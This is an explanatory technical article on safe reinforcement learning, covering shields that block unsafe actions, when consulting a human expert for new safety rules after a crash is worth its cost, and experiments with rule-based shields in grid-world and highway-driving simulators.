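# Human experts as a source of safety rules for learning agents: when asking is worth the cost

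## When consulting an expert is worth the cost

Human experts are one source of safety rules for programs that learn by trial and error. A safety rule determines whether the program may take a proposed action in a given situation. An example is "Do not accelerate if the car could no longer stop behind the vehicle in front." Engineers can write such rules before learning starts, but they will not foresee every accident. When the program does something harmful, its operators can let it continue and risk the same harm again, or stop it and ask an expert to work out what went wrong and write a rule to prevent a repeat. Stopping takes expert time, and the new rule may also forbid harmless actions. One inequality covers most of the factors that decide between the two options.

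### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by acting in an environment, which may be a video game, a simulated road or a real one. At each step the agent observes the current state (for a car, its own position and speed and those of nearby vehicles) and picks an action, such as braking or changing lane. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and the agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the total reward. Most algorithms discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as arrival or a crash, and training often takes many thousands of episodes.

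At the start, the agent doesn't know which actions pay off, so it has to try them. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a balance between exploration (trying new actions to gather information) and exploitation (using the best actions found so far). Exploration can cause harm because an agent that cannot predict what an action does may find out only by taking it. Exploitation can also be unsafe, since the best policy found so far can still include unsafe actions.

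One accident is rarely enough to teach such an agent. The algorithms average over many steps to limit the influence of chance events, so a single bad reward changes the policy only a little. The harm may also appear long after the mistake that caused it. The mistake is an action taken in a particular situation, while the unsafe outcome is the harmful event it leads to, such as a collision. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) illustrates the difference with a chain of states where every available action leads to the next state and the last state is a disaster. An agent that learns to avoid only the final step is no safer, because the mistake was the action that led into the chain. In continuous environments, where positions and speeds can take any value, the agent also practically never meets the same state twice, so what it learns about one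 state helps only if it carries over to similar ones.

Some standard algorithms reduce harm by keeping the expected cost of unsafe events below a threshold, and others by penalising uncertain returns. According to Shperberg and colleagues, agents trained in these ways still repeat mistakes unless the threshold is so low that they earn little reward, for instance because they do not move at all. Another standard remedy is to give the agent a very large negative reward for every crash. The agent then learns to avoid the danger only in that task, although the danger is usually the same in every task, and it may either forget the lesson or become too cautious to earn much reward.

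### The shield

A shield is a component between agent and environment that blocks or replaces actions judged unsafe. Formally it is a function S(s, a) that equals 1 if the agent may take action a in state s and 0 if it may not. Applying the shield to a policy π produces a new policy π′:

π′(a | s) = π(a | s) · S(s, a) / Z, if the shield allows at least one action in state s;

π′(a | s) = π_default(a | s), if it allows none.

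Z is the total probability that the original policy gave to the allowed actions, or the sum of π(a | s) · S(s, a) over all actions. Multiplying by S sets the probability of every blocked action to zero, and dividing by Z rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. For example, a car's policy might accelerate with probability 0.5, hold its speed with 0.3 and brake with 0.2. If the shield blocks acceleration, Z is 0.5, and the car now holds its speed with probability 0.6 and brakes with 0.4. If the shield blocks every action, a default policy takes over, which might brake a car, land a drone or do nothing.

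This procedure assumes the shield is accurate. A false positive is a safe action that a rule marks as unsafe, and a false negative is an unsafe action that a rule lets through. (Some papers swap the two terms.) False negatives expose the agent to harm, while false positives reduce its reward, because the blocked action may have been the best one available.

Masking the policy in this way is called pre-shielding, because the agent chooses only among the actions that remain. In post-shielding, the agent chooses first and the shield replaces the action if it is unsafe. Post-shielding is easier to add to an existing algorithm but can cause learning errors. If the agent chose to accelerate and the shield braked instead, the learning algorithm should credit the resulting reward to braking, but a careless implementation credits it to accelerating.

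The first shields for learning agents came from rules and models that engineers supplied in advance. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains the construction with a delivery drone that flies between buildings in gusty wind. The engineers provide a specification ("do not crash into a building") and a simplified map of how actions and wind move the drone from cell to cell. An algorithm starts with a list of the cells where the drone would have crashed. It then repeatedly adds every cell from which the wind can force the drone into a listed cell, whatever the drone does, until the list stops growing. The shield permits only actions that keep the drone out of listed cells in any wind, so the drone never crashes if the map is right.

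Worst-case guarantees of this kind can be too strict to be useful. A probabilistic shield instead permits an action if it will still be possible afterwards to keep the chance of a crash within a fixed number of steps at or below some limit ε. In one demonstration in the article, the wind could displace the drone with a probability of 5%, and the shields looked 20 steps ahead with limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower limits led to fewer safety violations, but the two shields that tolerated some risk led to faster learning and higher reward than either no shield or the zero-risk shield. The zero-risk shield sent the drone on a long detour around a building.

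### Four ways to supply safety knowledge

People can put their knowledge into a shield, or into the agent's decisions more directly, at four different moments.

An expert can write safety rules before the agent starts, with no further work once it is running. These rules can be if-then statements with probabilities attached. In an example on AIhub, a website about AI research, accelerating with an obstacle in front leads to a crash with probability 0.9, and turning left or right with an obstacle on that side leads to one with probability 0.4. If sensor readings imply that the chance of an obstacle is 0.8 in front, 0.2 on the left and 0.5 on the right, the crash risk is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for accelerating, 0.08 for turning left and 0.20 for turning right. However, somebody has to think of each hazard beforehand, and rare hazards are hard to think of.

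A person can also watch the agent and block bad actions as they happen. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) uses a small grid world with lava pits as an example. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the human blocks the action, keeps the agent in its current cell and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The person does not need a complete list of hazards, because they only have to judge the states the agent reaches. However, they have to watch every step, and Abel and colleagues thought this would take so much work and slow training so much that they used programs in place of humans in their own experiments.

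Their paper also contains an early result on how much the overseer may get wrong. Suppose the overseer estimates the long-run value of every action in every state, with no estimate off by more than β. If it blocks only actions that look more than 2β worse than the best-looking one, it never blocks the best action, because even if that action's estimate is β too low and a rival's is β too high, the best action looks at most 2β worse. A bad action may also be allowed, but its true value is at most 4β below the optimum. Abel and colleagues state this bound for the agent's policy as a whole, but their proof compares single actions, and an agent that loses up to 4β at each of several steps can lose more than that over an episode. The result is still a good guide for an unsure expert, who should block an action only when the difference is clearly larger than the possible error.

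The third option is for the agent to ask a human before it acts. Each query concerns a single action or run, and the human is idle until one arrives. In *PACT*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) built a household robot that works this way and tested it with simulated people. At each step, the robot decides whether it knows enough about what the person wants or should ask first. Its score is the share of correctly assisted steps divided by one plus the number of questions per step, so asking lowers the score. A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6, while one that asks at every second step has to be right 90% of the time to score the same.

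Finally, a person or a program can analyse a failure after it has happened. A consultation is one request for such an analyser to explain a failure and supply rules. Shperberg and colleagues point out that experts already do this kind of work after aircraft accidents and crashes of automated cars. Programs have begun to do it too. *AIR* (2026) describes a system in which an agent built on a language model writes a new blocking rule after an incident. One such rule stops any plan to copy files from system directories into a user's folders.

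The value of an analysis depends on how far its result generalises. The most literal response to a failure is to store the exact state-action pair and block it from then on. If the diagnosis was right, a list of such pairs never produces a false positive, and agents can share it. But in a continuous environment it prevents almost nothing, because the exact state almost never recurs. A good analyser instead finds a rule for a class of mistakes, meaning all the mistakes that one rule, or one set of rules from a single consultation, would prevent. A rule against tailgating, for example, covers countless combinations of speed and distance. A rule this general may also block some safe actions.

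### A break-even calculation

In *A Rule-Based Shield*, Shperberg, Liu and colleagues (2022) had an expert write rules after each simulated crash. They assume that learning to avoid a mistake is always worth more than the expert's time. They think this is likely to hold for automated driving, where companies spend heavily and lives are at stake. The following arithmetic uses invented numbers to illustrate when the assumption holds.

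Suppose the agent has just made a harmful mistake and has N episodes left to run. In each of them it will make a mistake of the same class with probability r, at a harm of H each time. Without a new rule the expected harm per episode is therefore rH. A rule that covers a share q of the class saves qrH of this, and the remaining share, 1 − q, consists of false negatives. The rule also blocks f safe actions per episode on average, at a loss of l each, which costs fl. If the consultation costs c, it is worth having when

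N(qrH − fl) > c.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | episodes left | 10,000 |
| r | probability per episode that the mistake recurs | 0.001 |
| H | harm per mistake | 1,000 |
| q | share of the class that the rule covers | 0.9 |
| f | safe actions blocked per episode | 0.05 |
| l | loss per blocked safe action | 2 |
| c | cost of the consultation | 500 |

All costs are in the same unit, which might be dollars or points of reward. With the example values, the rule saves 0.9 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 0.9 per episode and costs 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, a net gain of 0.8. Over 10,000 episodes the gain is 8,000, or 7,500 after subtracting the consultation's cost of 500. The gain equals that cost after 500 / 0.8 = 625 episodes.

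If a less precise rule blocks one safe action in every second episode (f = 0.5), the loss rises to 1.0 per episode, which is more than the 0.9 that the rule saves. The rule is then not worth having even if the expert works for free, and a longer run only adds to the loss. The loss equals the saving at f = 0.45. The precision of a rule therefore matters more than the expert's fee. Halving the fee brings break-even forward from 625 episodes to 313, but lowering the fee cannot make up for a rule that loses more through false positives than it saves.

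Coverage, by contrast, can be low. With the other values unchanged, a rule that covers just over 15% of the class still offsets the 500. An expert who is unsure how far to generalise may therefore do better with a narrow rule. A rule that catches half the class and never blocks a safe action gains 5,000 over the run, compared with 3,000 for one that catches 90% but blocks 0.3 safe actions per episode.

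N should count the episodes of every agent that uses the rule. Ten cars that share a shield reach the 625 episodes after about 63 each, so an operator with a large fleet can justify consultations that would not be worthwhile for a single machine. Shperberg and colleagues expect the demand for expert effort to shrink quickly over time, because the common mistakes will already have rules and new ones will become scarce. New mistakes will also tend to recur less often, which lowers the probability r and makes a consultation harder to justify. In the example, a mistake that recurs less than once in 6,000 episodes no longer justifies a fee of 500, unless it does more harm than the common ones.

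### Asking about a single action

A much older line of research, which goes back to Chow's work on pattern recognition, deals with whether to ask before a particular action. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for a classifier that may decline to answer. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) states the general rule, which is to give the best available answer unless its expected loss exceeds the cost of declining. If a wrong action does harm H with probability p, and a question costs k, the agent should ask when pH > k, or equivalently when p > k/H. With a harm of 1,000 and a question that costs 5, it should ask whenever the chance of harm exceeds 0.5%.

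*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) considers a case with two possible labels, where the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining to answer. The classifier should answer "positive" if the probability of that label is above 0.8, "negative" if it is below 0.2, and decline in between. A rough estimate of the probability can be good enough, since it only has to fall on the correct side of each threshold. For example, 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer.

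The modern version of the rule accounts for the fact that experts also make errors. According to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a system should defer to an expert when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of the query. The survey adds that in a sequence of decisions, an early irreversible error can rule out every good continuation, so a timely question is more valuable than its effect on the next step alone would suggest.

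Chow's rule and the break-even calculation can give opposite answers about the same failure. The consultation in the example costs 500 and has an expected return of only 0.8 in the next episode, so it is justified only because the rule is reused over thousands of episodes. Conversely, an expert may be able to judge each situation on sight but not to put that judgement into a general rule. If each question costs little, asking about individual situations can then be worthwhile, whereas a consultation would yield only a rule with too many false positives.

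Chow's rule also requires the true probability of an error, and learning systems have only estimates. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), concludes that the rule is not appropriate with estimated probabilities and that a threshold tuned on measured error rates is preferable. The survey also distinguishes two reasons for declining to predict: a case may be ambiguous, with conflicting evidence, or novel, unlike anything in the training data. Novelty is the more serious problem for safety, because a confidence score learned from ordinary traffic can be high in a situation the agent has never encountered, and the agent then won't ask for help. Analysis after a failure avoids this problem because the crash triggers the consultation, whatever the confidence score.

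The cost of a question also has several parts. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person who looks after several AI agents, with separate costs for interrupting the person, for the time the person takes to answer and for every period in which a task remains unfinished. An agent can also search for the missing information itself, at a further cost. An agent's own uncertainty is not enough to decide whether it should ask. If it has other work to do, it can do better by asking early, since the answer may arrive while it works. Which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions that are waiting. The paper proposes a policy that estimates how pairs of tasks delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases, this policy cost 18 to 31% less on average than three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct,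 so it leaves out the cost of bad advice. For a consultation after a crash, c should include the expert's fee, the halted training and whatever else the expert would have done with the time.

Research on agents that must query to observe rewards covers a case between the single question and the reusable rule. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that sees an action's reward only if it incurs a fixed query cost, for instance because a person has to judge the result. The agent's goal is to maximise total reward minus total query cost. It should therefore query whenever the expected value of the information, including its value for all later decisions, exceeds the cost. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the human labour behind the rewards as the main reason to study the problem.

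One heuristic that Krueger and colleagues tested has almost the same form as the break-even inequality. It sets the number of queries for each state-action pair to k · E · VOI / c, where E is the number of episodes left, VOI is the estimated gain per episode from knowing the reward, c is the query cost and k is a constant that scales the number of queries. With k = 1, 1,000 episodes left, a gain of 0.02 per episode and a query cost of 2, the agent should query ten times. With 100 episodes left, it should query once.

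In the simplest version of the problem, the agent chooses repeatedly among a few options with unknown average rewards. It should make all its queries at the beginning and then stop for good. If it skips a query, it enters the next round with the same information and less time to use an answer, so a query that was not worth making before cannot become worth making later. Agents that judge each query separately stop too early. One more observation seldom changes which option looks best, so its value appears to be close to zero, although ten observations together might change the choice. An operator could make the same mistake with safety rules. If they ask only whether one consultation will noticeably lower the crash rate, they may decline every time, even if twenty consultations together would prevent most crashes.

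### What the calculation leaves out

The failure rate, r, is the least certain number in the inequality. If the first failure of its kind comes in episode 1,000, the obvious estimate is one in 1,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 40,000 to one in 270. At the low end, the rule in the example saves 0.02 per episode and costs 0.1, so it does more harm than good. At the high end, it saves 3.3 per episode and repays the consultation in about 155 episodes. Waiting for a second failure would narrow the range, but in the example that failure does 1,000 in harm, twice the price of the consultation. When the harm is large compared with the fee, it is usually better to consult after the first failure and remove the rule later if it blocks too much.

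The inequality also assumes that r is constant, but a learning agent may improve without help. If the probability of the mistake halves every 1,000 episodes, the rule prevents harm worth about 1,300 over the whole run instead of 9,000. If its false positives continue at the same rate, they still cost 1,000, which leaves 300, less than the fee of 500. The consultation is worthwhile if the operators retire the rule after roughly 3,200 episodes, when it starts to cost more than it saves. The rule's net saving is then about 840, which exceeds the fee. This works only if the agent keeps improving while the shield is in place, which is uncertain. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that visits to unsafe states can help an agent understand its task. A shield prevents those visits, so the agent may make the mistake once the rule is removed.

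Finally, the designer must give H a value to use the inequality, and for some harms, a death above all, many people would refuse to name one. Setting H to infinity does not help, because every rule that prevents any harm would then be justified, whatever else it blocks, and the best agent would be one that never moves. Franc and colleagues analyse an alternative for classifiers whose errors and refusals cannot be measured in a common unit. The designer sets a limit on the expected loss among the answers the classifier gives, then looks for the classifier that answers as often as possible within that limit. For a shield, the designer would set the highest tolerable rate of mistakes and choose, among the sets of rules that meet it, the one that blocks the fewest safe actions. Franc and colleagues prove that the solution has the same form as Chow's rule, in which the system declines to answer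 when the expected loss exceeds a threshold. The designer therefore does not have to state a value for H, but the limit still determines how many safe actions the system will give up to avoid one more mistake.

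## Rules written by an expert after each crash

Consulting an expert after each crash grew out of a simpler method that needed no expert. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg and colleagues added a shield to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes its policy in small steps. The shield in the resulting algorithm, ShieldPPO, is a table of the exact state-action pairs that caused a catastrophe. The table starts empty, so the agent has to make each mistake once.

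### A table of past mistakes

The test environment was LavaGrid, a grid world in which an agent walks from a fixed start to a fixed goal. About 94% of episodes contain no lava. In the rest, lava covers some of the tiles, with a probability that rises steeply along the best route to the goal. The agent cannot see the lava, but it receives a code for the layout, so it has to learn the dangerous steps of each layout separately. There are about 2 × 10^25 layouts, and the rarest ones share a single code. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1,000 for stepping into lava.

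Over five runs, ShieldPPO was the only method that reliably found the best route. Two versions of Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, an algorithm that guards against the worst outcomes, learned to stay almost still, as did plain PPO in most runs. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts its penalty for unsafe events during training, also ended with a negative return. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost at every update, did better and settled on a good but suboptimal policy.

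Shperberg and colleagues suspect that PPO stopped moving because it kept stepping into the same lava, and each large penalty made movement look worse. ShieldPPO incurs the penalty once for each common mistake and can then explore without it. The agents that almost never moved had the lowest mistake rate, so a ranking by mistakes alone would have put them above ShieldPPO.

The table also remained useful when the task changed. In another test, the goal could be in any of three corners, and every tile had a 0.5% chance of lava. ShieldPPO found the optimal policy after 30,000 steps on average, while every other method ended up standing still. The table's record of mistakes made on the way to one corner also helped with the other two.

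Ten agents that shared one table converged to the optimal policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables, and made fewer mistakes as a group. Ten agents without any table never found a good policy.

No expert was consulted in these experiments, because the environment labelled each catastrophic action. A real road provides no such labels. Besides diagnosis by an expert, Shperberg and colleagues suggested that a program could run a simulator backwards from the crash to find the action that made it unavoidable.

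A table also grows with every mistake. An operator can delete entries that the agent rarely triggers, since a better policy will never repeat many of the early mistakes. Another option is a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored entry but sometimes reports one that was never stored. A shield built on it would block every recorded mistake, with some false positives.

In continuous environments, the main problem is how little of the table each crash fills in, not storage. In the driving simulator that the group used next, an observation contains the position, speed and heading of 11 vehicles, at least 44 numbers in all. Even if the table rounded each number to one of ten values, it would have 10^44 possible situations, and each crash would fill in only one. In that simulator, ShieldPPO with a table performed the same as PPO without one.

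The group also trained a classifier to separate safe from unsafe actions, with equal numbers of both in each update because safe actions are far more common. Unlike a table, the classifier can generalise, but it can also block safe actions and let a recorded mistake through again. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a newer shield that also needs no expert. A program estimates how the environment behaves from the agent's own experience and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes. Both methods save the expert's time, but they have to gather data to make a generalisation that an expert can sometimes make from a single crash.

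### From a crash to a rule

In *A Rule-Based Shield*, Shperberg and colleagues leave the generalisation to an analyser called the Mistake Analysis Entity. The agent learns that a collision has happened but not which action caused it, so it has less information than in LavaGrid. The method has five steps.

1. The analyser receives the trajectory, which is the record of states and actions that led to the collision.
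2. It identifies the mistake (s, a).
3. It returns a set of rules P_t. Each rule p is a small shield of its own, so p(s, a) = 0 means that it forbids the action.
4. The new rules join a database, which may have started empty or with rules that engineers wrote in advance.
5. From then on, the shield blocks any action that at least one rule in the database forbids, for every agent that uses the database.

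The rules have to meet two formal demands. Let L(s, a) be the true safety label of an action, 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not. After a mistake (s, a),

- at least one rule p in P_t must have p(s, a) = 0;
- for every rule p in P_t and every pair (s′, a′), p(s′, a′) = 0 must imply L(s′, a′) = 0.

The rules must block the mistake the agent has just made, and they must never block a safe action. A rule that forbids only the exact pair (s, a) meets both requirements, and an analyser who always wrote such rules would reproduce ShieldPPO's table. How many other cases a rule covers depends on the analyser's skill.

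Two mistakes are equivalent for a given analyser if every set of rules it might return blocks both or neither. One expert may treat all rear-end collisions as a single class, while another writes separate rules for highways and intersections, which creates more, smaller classes. A class can also contain just one mistake. Each class requires at most one consultation, because the rules the analyser returns after the first mistake block all the others in that class.

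This guarantee depends on a correct diagnosis. Suppose a car changes lane too early, ends up too close to another vehicle, brakes and crashes. If the expert blames the braking, the new rule may forbid a safe action, and the agent will repeat the lane change. Diagnosis is harder when an action leads to a crash only occasionally, and the label L can mark such an action only as safe or unsafe.

Shperberg and colleagues concede that human experts will sometimes write rules that block safe actions, despite the requirement of no false positives. They consider such errors tolerable in practice if the effect on the reward is small. But any single rule can block an action, so the errors of different rules add up. If each of 28 rules wrongly blocked a different 0.5% of safe actions, the shield would block 14% of them. Rules that an agent can learn to override would limit this loss.

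Faulty rules can also leave the agent with no permitted action. In the driving experiment, the default policy picked a random action in that case. If false positives have blocked every action, a random choice could cause a crash that the agent would have avoided without a shield. Shperberg and colleagues suggest ranking the possible outcomes instead, for example by risk of injury or kinetic energy, but leave this to future work.

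### Six driving tasks and 28 rules

The experiment used a simulator called Highway. Each episode was one of six equally likely tasks: driving on a highway, merging into another lane, coping with a vehicle that merges into the agent's lane, turning left at an intersection, driving on a two-way road, and making a U-turn. The vehicles' positions, starting speeds and behaviour varied between episodes. The agent could speed up or slow down by 5 m/s, move one lane to the left or right, or carry on as before. Every task rewarded high speed and penalised collisions, which ended the episode.

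After each collision, the system paused training and notified the expert, a co-author of the paper, who received the trajectory and a video of the episode. The expert then wrote rules as Python code or logical formulas, and training resumed. The agent made five main types of mistake: hitting the vehicle in front, hitting another vehicle while changing lane, hitting oncoming traffic, hitting an object on the road, and braking when the vehicle behind could not stop in time. Nobody would blame the agent for the last type, but the expert wrote rules against it too.

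The most common mistake was hitting the vehicle in front. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a public set of driving rules from the company Mobileye, already contains a remedy, which is a minimum gap of

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its highest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b_r, and the front car at no more than b_f. Everything before the minus sign is the distance that the rear car needs to stop, and the term after it is the distance that the front car needs.

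A simpler rule is enough in the simulator. It assumes that the vehicle ahead in the agent's lane brakes now and that the agent starts braking one step later. If accelerating would then lead to a crash, the agent may not accelerate. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, a step lasts one second and braking reduces speed by 5 m/s each second. If the agent speeds up to 25 m/s, it travels 25 metres before braking and another 62.5 metres while braking. The car in front stops within 40 metres. The agent may therefore accelerate only if the gap exceeds 47.5 metres. The rule needed no tuning, because its numbers came from the simulator. An expert writing the rule for real roads would have to estimate them, because braking distance varies with tyres and weather.

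Shperberg and colleagues compared the rule-based shield with six other methods: plain PPO, PPO with a very large penalty for collisions, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, and two versions of ShieldPPO, one with a table and one with a classifier. They repeated the experiment five times. They report returns and collision rates only as curves, but the ranking is clear.

With the expert's rules, the collision rate quickly fell almost to zero. The agent also learned faster than with PPO or ShieldPPO and ended with a higher return. CPO had about the same return and collision rate as this agent on the highway but did worse on the other five tasks. At the intersection, CPO had the lowest return of all the methods, and on the two-way road it learned a policy that always collided with oncoming vehicles. PPO-Lagrangian usually had a low return and still made many mistakes. Most methods outperformed the one with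 the very large penalty, and in some tasks even plain PPO did. ShieldPPO with a classifier beat plain PPO in most tasks, so some generalisation was possible without an expert.

The five runs required 28 different rules, with each run requiring between 24 and 26. The expert wrote most of each run's rules within the first 40,000 time steps and gradually added about four more after rarer kinds of crash. If every consultation produced at least one new rule, a run needed no more than 26 consultations. Shperberg and colleagues do not report how many hours these took, since they assumed from the start that consulting the expert would be worthwhile. The system counted how often each rule blocked an action. An operator could use such counts to estimate how often a mistake would recur, although the counts do not separate real mistakes from false positives.

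The experiment doesn't show how much the expert added to rules that already existed. RSS covers most of the mistakes the agent made, but none of the methods in the comparison started with the RSS rules in its database. An agent that did might have needed to consult the expert only a few times.

At least one crash would still have happened under RSS. Two other vehicles collided at an intersection, the impact pushed one of them in front of the agent, and the agent drove into it. RSS did not account for the sudden change in that vehicle's motion, although an attentive driver would have slowed down on seeing that the two were about to collide. Shperberg and colleagues cite this case to support their view that nobody can write all the rules beforehand.

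In another experiment, ten agents that shared one database made almost ten times fewer mistakes than ten agents with separate databases. Sharing also reduces the expert's work, because the same mistake leads to one consultation instead of up to ten. Unlike in LavaGrid, sharing hardly changed the speed of learning. In the highway tasks, an agent takes much longer to learn to drive well than to avoid the common mistakes, so sharing rules shortens only a small part of the training. The agents must also be similar, because a following distance that suits a car would be too short for a loaded lorry.

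### How fast new mistakes become rare

Shperberg and colleagues expect the effort of writing rules to shrink "at an exponential rate". Whether it does depends on how many classes of mistakes there are and how much their frequencies differ.

Suppose a mistake of class j occurs with probability p_j per episode until it has happened once, and never again after the expert has written a rule. The chance that class j has not yet appeared after n episodes is (1 − p_j)^n, or approximately e^(−p_j n). The expected number of new kinds of mistake per episode is then

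R(n) = Σ p_j e^(−p_j n),

where the sum runs over all classes. If there are K classes with the same probability p, R(n) equals K p e^(−pn), which does fall exponentially.

A long tail of rare classes slows the decline. Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007), in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, collect the mathematics of a similar problem, in which balls fall at random into infinitely many boxes of unequal probability and some boxes are still empty after n balls. Their results apply to mistakes if each box stands for a class. Under a power law with exponent 2, p_j = c / j², the tenth most common class is a hundred times rarer than the most common one. The rate of new mistakes is then

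R(n) ≈ ½ √(πc / n),

so it falls only as one over the square root of the number of episodes. The number of classes that have appeared grows roughly as √(πcn), without limit.

The following table compares the two cases. The agent starts with 28 mistakes per 1,000 episodes in both. In one case the mistakes come from 28 equally common classes, and in the other the class frequencies follow the power law.

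| Episodes so far | New mistakes per 1,000 episodes, equal classes | Rules so far, equal classes | New mistakes per 1,000 episodes, power law | Rules so far, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 18 | 3.7 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 28 | 1.2 | 23 |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 28 | 0.37 | 73 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 28 | 0.12 | 231 |

At first, new kinds of mistake become rare faster under the power law than with equally common classes, because a few very common classes account for most of the early crashes. After 10,000 episodes, the expert has written a similar number of rules in both cases. By then the rules cover all of the equally common classes, but under the power law a new kind of mistake still appears about once in 870 episodes. An early drop in consultations, like the one in the highway experiment, is therefore weak evidence for an exponential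 decline.

The overlap between the five highway runs is better evidence. Each run needed at least 24 of the same 28 rules, which suggests that the full list is short and that a single run finds nearly all of it. But the simulator chose among only six tasks, all equally likely. Shperberg and colleagues assume that real traffic has a long-tailed distribution, in which rear-end collisions are common and a deer suddenly crossing the road is rare. Their expectation of an exponential decline does not fit that assumption.

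The exponent of 2 is only an example. With an exponent of 3, the rate falls as n^(−2/3), and with an exponent of 1.5, it falls as n^(−1/3). Even if each class were half as common as the one before, the rate would fall only about as 1/n, and each new rule would take roughly twice as long to appear as the last. The decline is never exponential if the list of classes is infinite, because some classes are always too rare to have appeared yet.

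If the list of possible mistakes is finite, the expected rate of new ones has an upper bound that doesn't depend on how often each kind occurs. Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* considers software whose programmers correct each fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault with failure rate λ adds λe^(−λt) to the expected failure rate after time t. This is at most 1/(et), reached when λ = 1/t, so N faults together add at most N/(et). For 28 classes of mistakes and 10,000 episodes, the bound is about one new mistake in 970 episodes. The bound falls as 1/t because, in the worst case, every class has a rate of 1/t, which is low enough that it has a good chance of not having occurred yet.

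Bishop and Bloomfield also considered imperfect repairs. If programmers need d failures to diagnose each fault, the bound becomes d times higher. So if an expert had to see three crashes of the same kind before finding the cause, the bound would triple. A faulty correction matters less in the long run, as long as the programmers also correct any new fault it introduces.

Even if the rate of dangerous surprises declines exponentially as engineers fix them, it can decline too slowly to help. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two hypothetical driverless cars that each meet one dangerous surprise per million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each once in 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing reveals every kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each once in 100 billion miles. The same testing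 reveals 1% of them, and fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles. The decline is exponential for both cars because each car's surprises are all equally common, but the second car would need 100 billion miles to reduce its rate by 63%. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman now considers it unlikely that developers will solve this problem in the foreseeable future.

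The long tail also determines how quickly consultations lose value as a run goes on. Under the power law with exponent 2, a mistake that first appears in episode n would recur with an average probability of 1/(2n) per episode. In a run of 10,000 episodes, a mistake first seen in episode 1,000 would recur about 4.5 times without a rule, and one first seen in episode 8,000 about 0.13 times. With the harm of 1,000 and the fee of 500 from the break-even example, even a perfect rule prevents enough harm to cover the fee only if the mistake first appears in the first half of the run.

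Cheaper analysers, such as language models, could handle the later cases. In *REINS*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a driving planner that asks a language model for a new rule when no stored rule fits the scene, and stores the rule only if it passes a simulated test. They report nearly 50% fewer collisions and a steady fall in the share of scenes that require the language model. In theory, they claim only that this share does not rise as long as the mix of scenes stays the same, which is weaker than an exponential decline and would also hold with a long tail of rare cases.

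### Early mistakes under relaxed constraints

Most of the highway rules came from the start of training, when the agent could barely drive and its crashes hurt nobody. *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) studies a setting that tolerates such early mistakes. The agent must keep the expected cost of unsafe events under a limit once it is deployed, but the limit is looser during training, and training in a simulator may need no limit. In the paper's example, rescue workers can spend at most three minutes in freezing water, but they can practise in warmer water for up to 15.

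The training program tightens the limit step by step. In the linear version, after a fraction x of the training the limit is

d(x) = (1 − x) · d_training + x · d_deployment.

A dynamic version waits until the agent's rewards and costs have settled before it lowers the limit. If the agent settles on a policy that exceeds the current limit, the program makes the agent's actions more random so that the agent can find a better policy.

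A small grid world shows why a strict limit can hinder learning. The agent had to cross five river tiles to reach its goal and could spend at most five steps in the water. Agents trained with CPO or PPO-Lagrangian under that limit from the start stayed where they were, but both methods found the crossing when the limit tightened gradually.

The effect also appeared in Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks with hazards. Agents trained for 9.5 million steps under relaxed limits, then for another 500,000 under the full limits. The dynamic version achieved returns 40 to 900% higher than PPO-Lagrangian alone and 15 to 80% higher than CPO alone, with similar safety penalties after deployment. PPO-Lagrangian kept to the final limit with or without the relaxed start, but CPO often exceeded it either way.

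Relaxing the limit during training can also teach an agent unsafe behavior. In another grid, the agent could enter at most one river tile, and the safe route led around the water. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian found that route under the strict limit, but with the fixed schedules they learned to break the limit and kept breaking it. The dynamic version avoided this error.

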